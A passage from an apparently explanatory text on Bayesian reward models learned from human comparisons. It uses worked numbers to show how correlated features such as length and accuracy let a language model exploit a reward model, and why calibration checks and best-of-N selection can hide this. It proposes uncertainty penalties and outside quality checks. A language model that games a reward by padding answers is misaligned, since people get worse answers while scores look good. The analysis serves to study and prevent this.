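The last of these is the most harmful when a language model searches for high scores. Suppose the features are accuracy and length, both with N(0, 1) priors on their weights. In every training comparison, one answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer, and people prefer it 88% of the time. Even unlimited comparisons of this kind determine only the sum of the weights, which is 2 here, because the two features always vary together, as water and shade did in the berry plots. Each weight then has a posterior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71.

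Suppose one answer is five units longer than usual but no more accurate, and another is one unit more accurate but no longer. Their posterior mean scores are 5 and 1, and the probability that the accurate answer deserves the higher score is only 0.17. If length is worthless, the true rewards are 0 and 2. A single reward model would not reveal the problem, but the posterior at least shows a standard deviation of 3.5 for the long answer. A designer could subtract a multiple of this standard deviation from the score, or ask people about answers in which accuracy and length don't increase together.

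A common way to check calibration is to group held-out comparisons by predicted probability and see whether people prefer the first answer as often as predicted. In this example, the model would pass this check on comparisons like those in training, since it predicts 88% whatever the weight on length, so the test has to include the kinds of answer that the language model will produce after training.

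The highest score also tends to overestimate the true reward when errors are independent and average zero. If true rewards and errors both have a variance of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 answers has an average score of 2.5 and an average true reward of 1.25. The Gaussian update would correct this by halving every score, but it requires the error variance, which comparisons alone don't provide.

The posterior covers only uncertainty about what people would choose. If raters prefer longer answers because they look more thorough, additional comparisons make the agent more certain that length is valuable. To detect the error, the agent needs evidence from outside the comparisons, such as independent checks of answer quality.
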